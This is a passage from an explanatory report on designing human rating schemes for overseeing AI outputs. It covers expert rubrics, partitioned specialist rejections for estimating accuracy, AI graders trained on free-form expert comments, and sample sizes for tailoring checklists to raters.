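|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expert with little useful knowledge beyond the list | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Expert with much useful knowledge beyond the list | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Averaging the rubric total with the overall rating turns a loss of 0.05 into a small gain for the most knowledgeable expert, but it removes more than a quarter of the rubric's benefit for the novice. A developer could therefore use the rubric total alone for lay raters and add the overall rating only for specialists whose judgement has proved accurate.

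### Asking experts only what their field can rule out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist only about their own field. Suppose an AI has to decide whether a patient has a heart disease, a cancer, an infection or a neurological disorder. Software picks one of the four matching specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A cardiologist who says no has ruled out heart disease, though the right answer is still unknown.

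Software can estimate the AI's accuracy from these rejections alone. Let K be the number of options, A the AI's accuracy, and q the share of cases in which the AI did not choose the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct AI answer always avoids that option. A wrong one hits it with a probability of 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was picked at random. Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

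If there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more labels. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

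Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing sets of questions. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, rejections gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, rejections gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a typical error of about 16 points, and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. Combining both kinds of label gave steadier results than using either alone.

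The researchers generated the rejections from answer keys, so no specialist took part and every rejection was right, whereas real specialists would make mistakes. If they wrongly reject the correct option 10% of the time, an AI that is 80% accurate on four-option questions would appear to be about 73% accurate. The method also needs questions with a fixed set of answers, and it estimates average accuracy, not whether each answer is correct. It is appealing because specialists use only knowledge they have, but the study did not compare it with asking them the whole question.

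### Letting experts judge without a form

The opposite approach lets the expert work freely and puts the structure into software. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), an expert reads an AI's output, writes detailed comments in any form, and gives a score. An AI grader learns from the comments and then scores many more outputs while the model is being trained. The expert periodically corrects the grader.

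Ye and Benton measured how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores they could get with far fewer expert judgements. Giving the grader a rubric based on the expert's comments achieved at most about 35% of that improvement. Training the grader on the full comments achieved about 80% for short stories, with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it for AI safety research plans, with 10 times fewer. The rubric therefore seems to have captured only part of what the comments contained. Graders trained on the scores without the comments were much less robust.

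However, the "expert" was a stronger AI model, which doesn't get bored and can write long comments with little effort. The experiment also didn't test whether the expert would have judged better or worse with a rubric of its own.

### Why schemes usually have to suit groups

Ideally, a developer would measure whether a checklist helps each rater and give it only to those it helps. This takes far more test items than most raters could judge. If a rater has an accuracy of p and judges n items with the checklist and n different items without it, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an effect of size d to equal two standard errors,

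n = 8p(1 − p)/d².

With an accuracy of about 80% and an effect of 5 points, n is 8 × 0.16/0.0025 = 512.

| Effect of the checklist | Items with it | Items without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 512 | 512 |
| 10 points | 128 | 128 |
| 20 points | 32 | 32 |

Even 512 items each way would detect a true 5-point effect only about half the time, because the measured effect would fall below two standard errors as often as above. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,030 items each way. At six minutes per item, the smaller test of 1,024 items would take a lawyer 102 hours and cost about $41,000 at $400 an hour. Every item would also need a reliable gold label, and the lawyer's skill might change during the test.

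Fifty lawyers could provide the same number of verdicts by each judging 11 items with the checklist and 11 without it. This would estimate the checklist's average effect on lawyers like them, and the estimate's precision would also depend on how much the effect varies between lawyers. The developer could run the same test with lay raters and then give each group whichever version suits it better. Placing a new rater in a group is much easier than measuring the checklist's effect on that person. Professional qualifications may be enough, and a 100-item test measures accuracy with a standard error of only 4 percentage points.

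The algebra tutorial could adapt to individuals because it tested only whether a student knew the next step. The conclusion that such a student no longer needed the guidance came from earlier research. A developer could adapt a rating scheme to each rater in the same way, but only after a group experiment has shown that people who pass the test judge better without the checklist.

A checklist that lowers the lawyers' average may still help some of them. Making it optional would let those lawyers keep it, but people don't always choose the aid that helps them most. Participants in the college experiments preferred the method that did worse, and programmers who compared two breakdowns of a program picked the more useful one no more often than chance.
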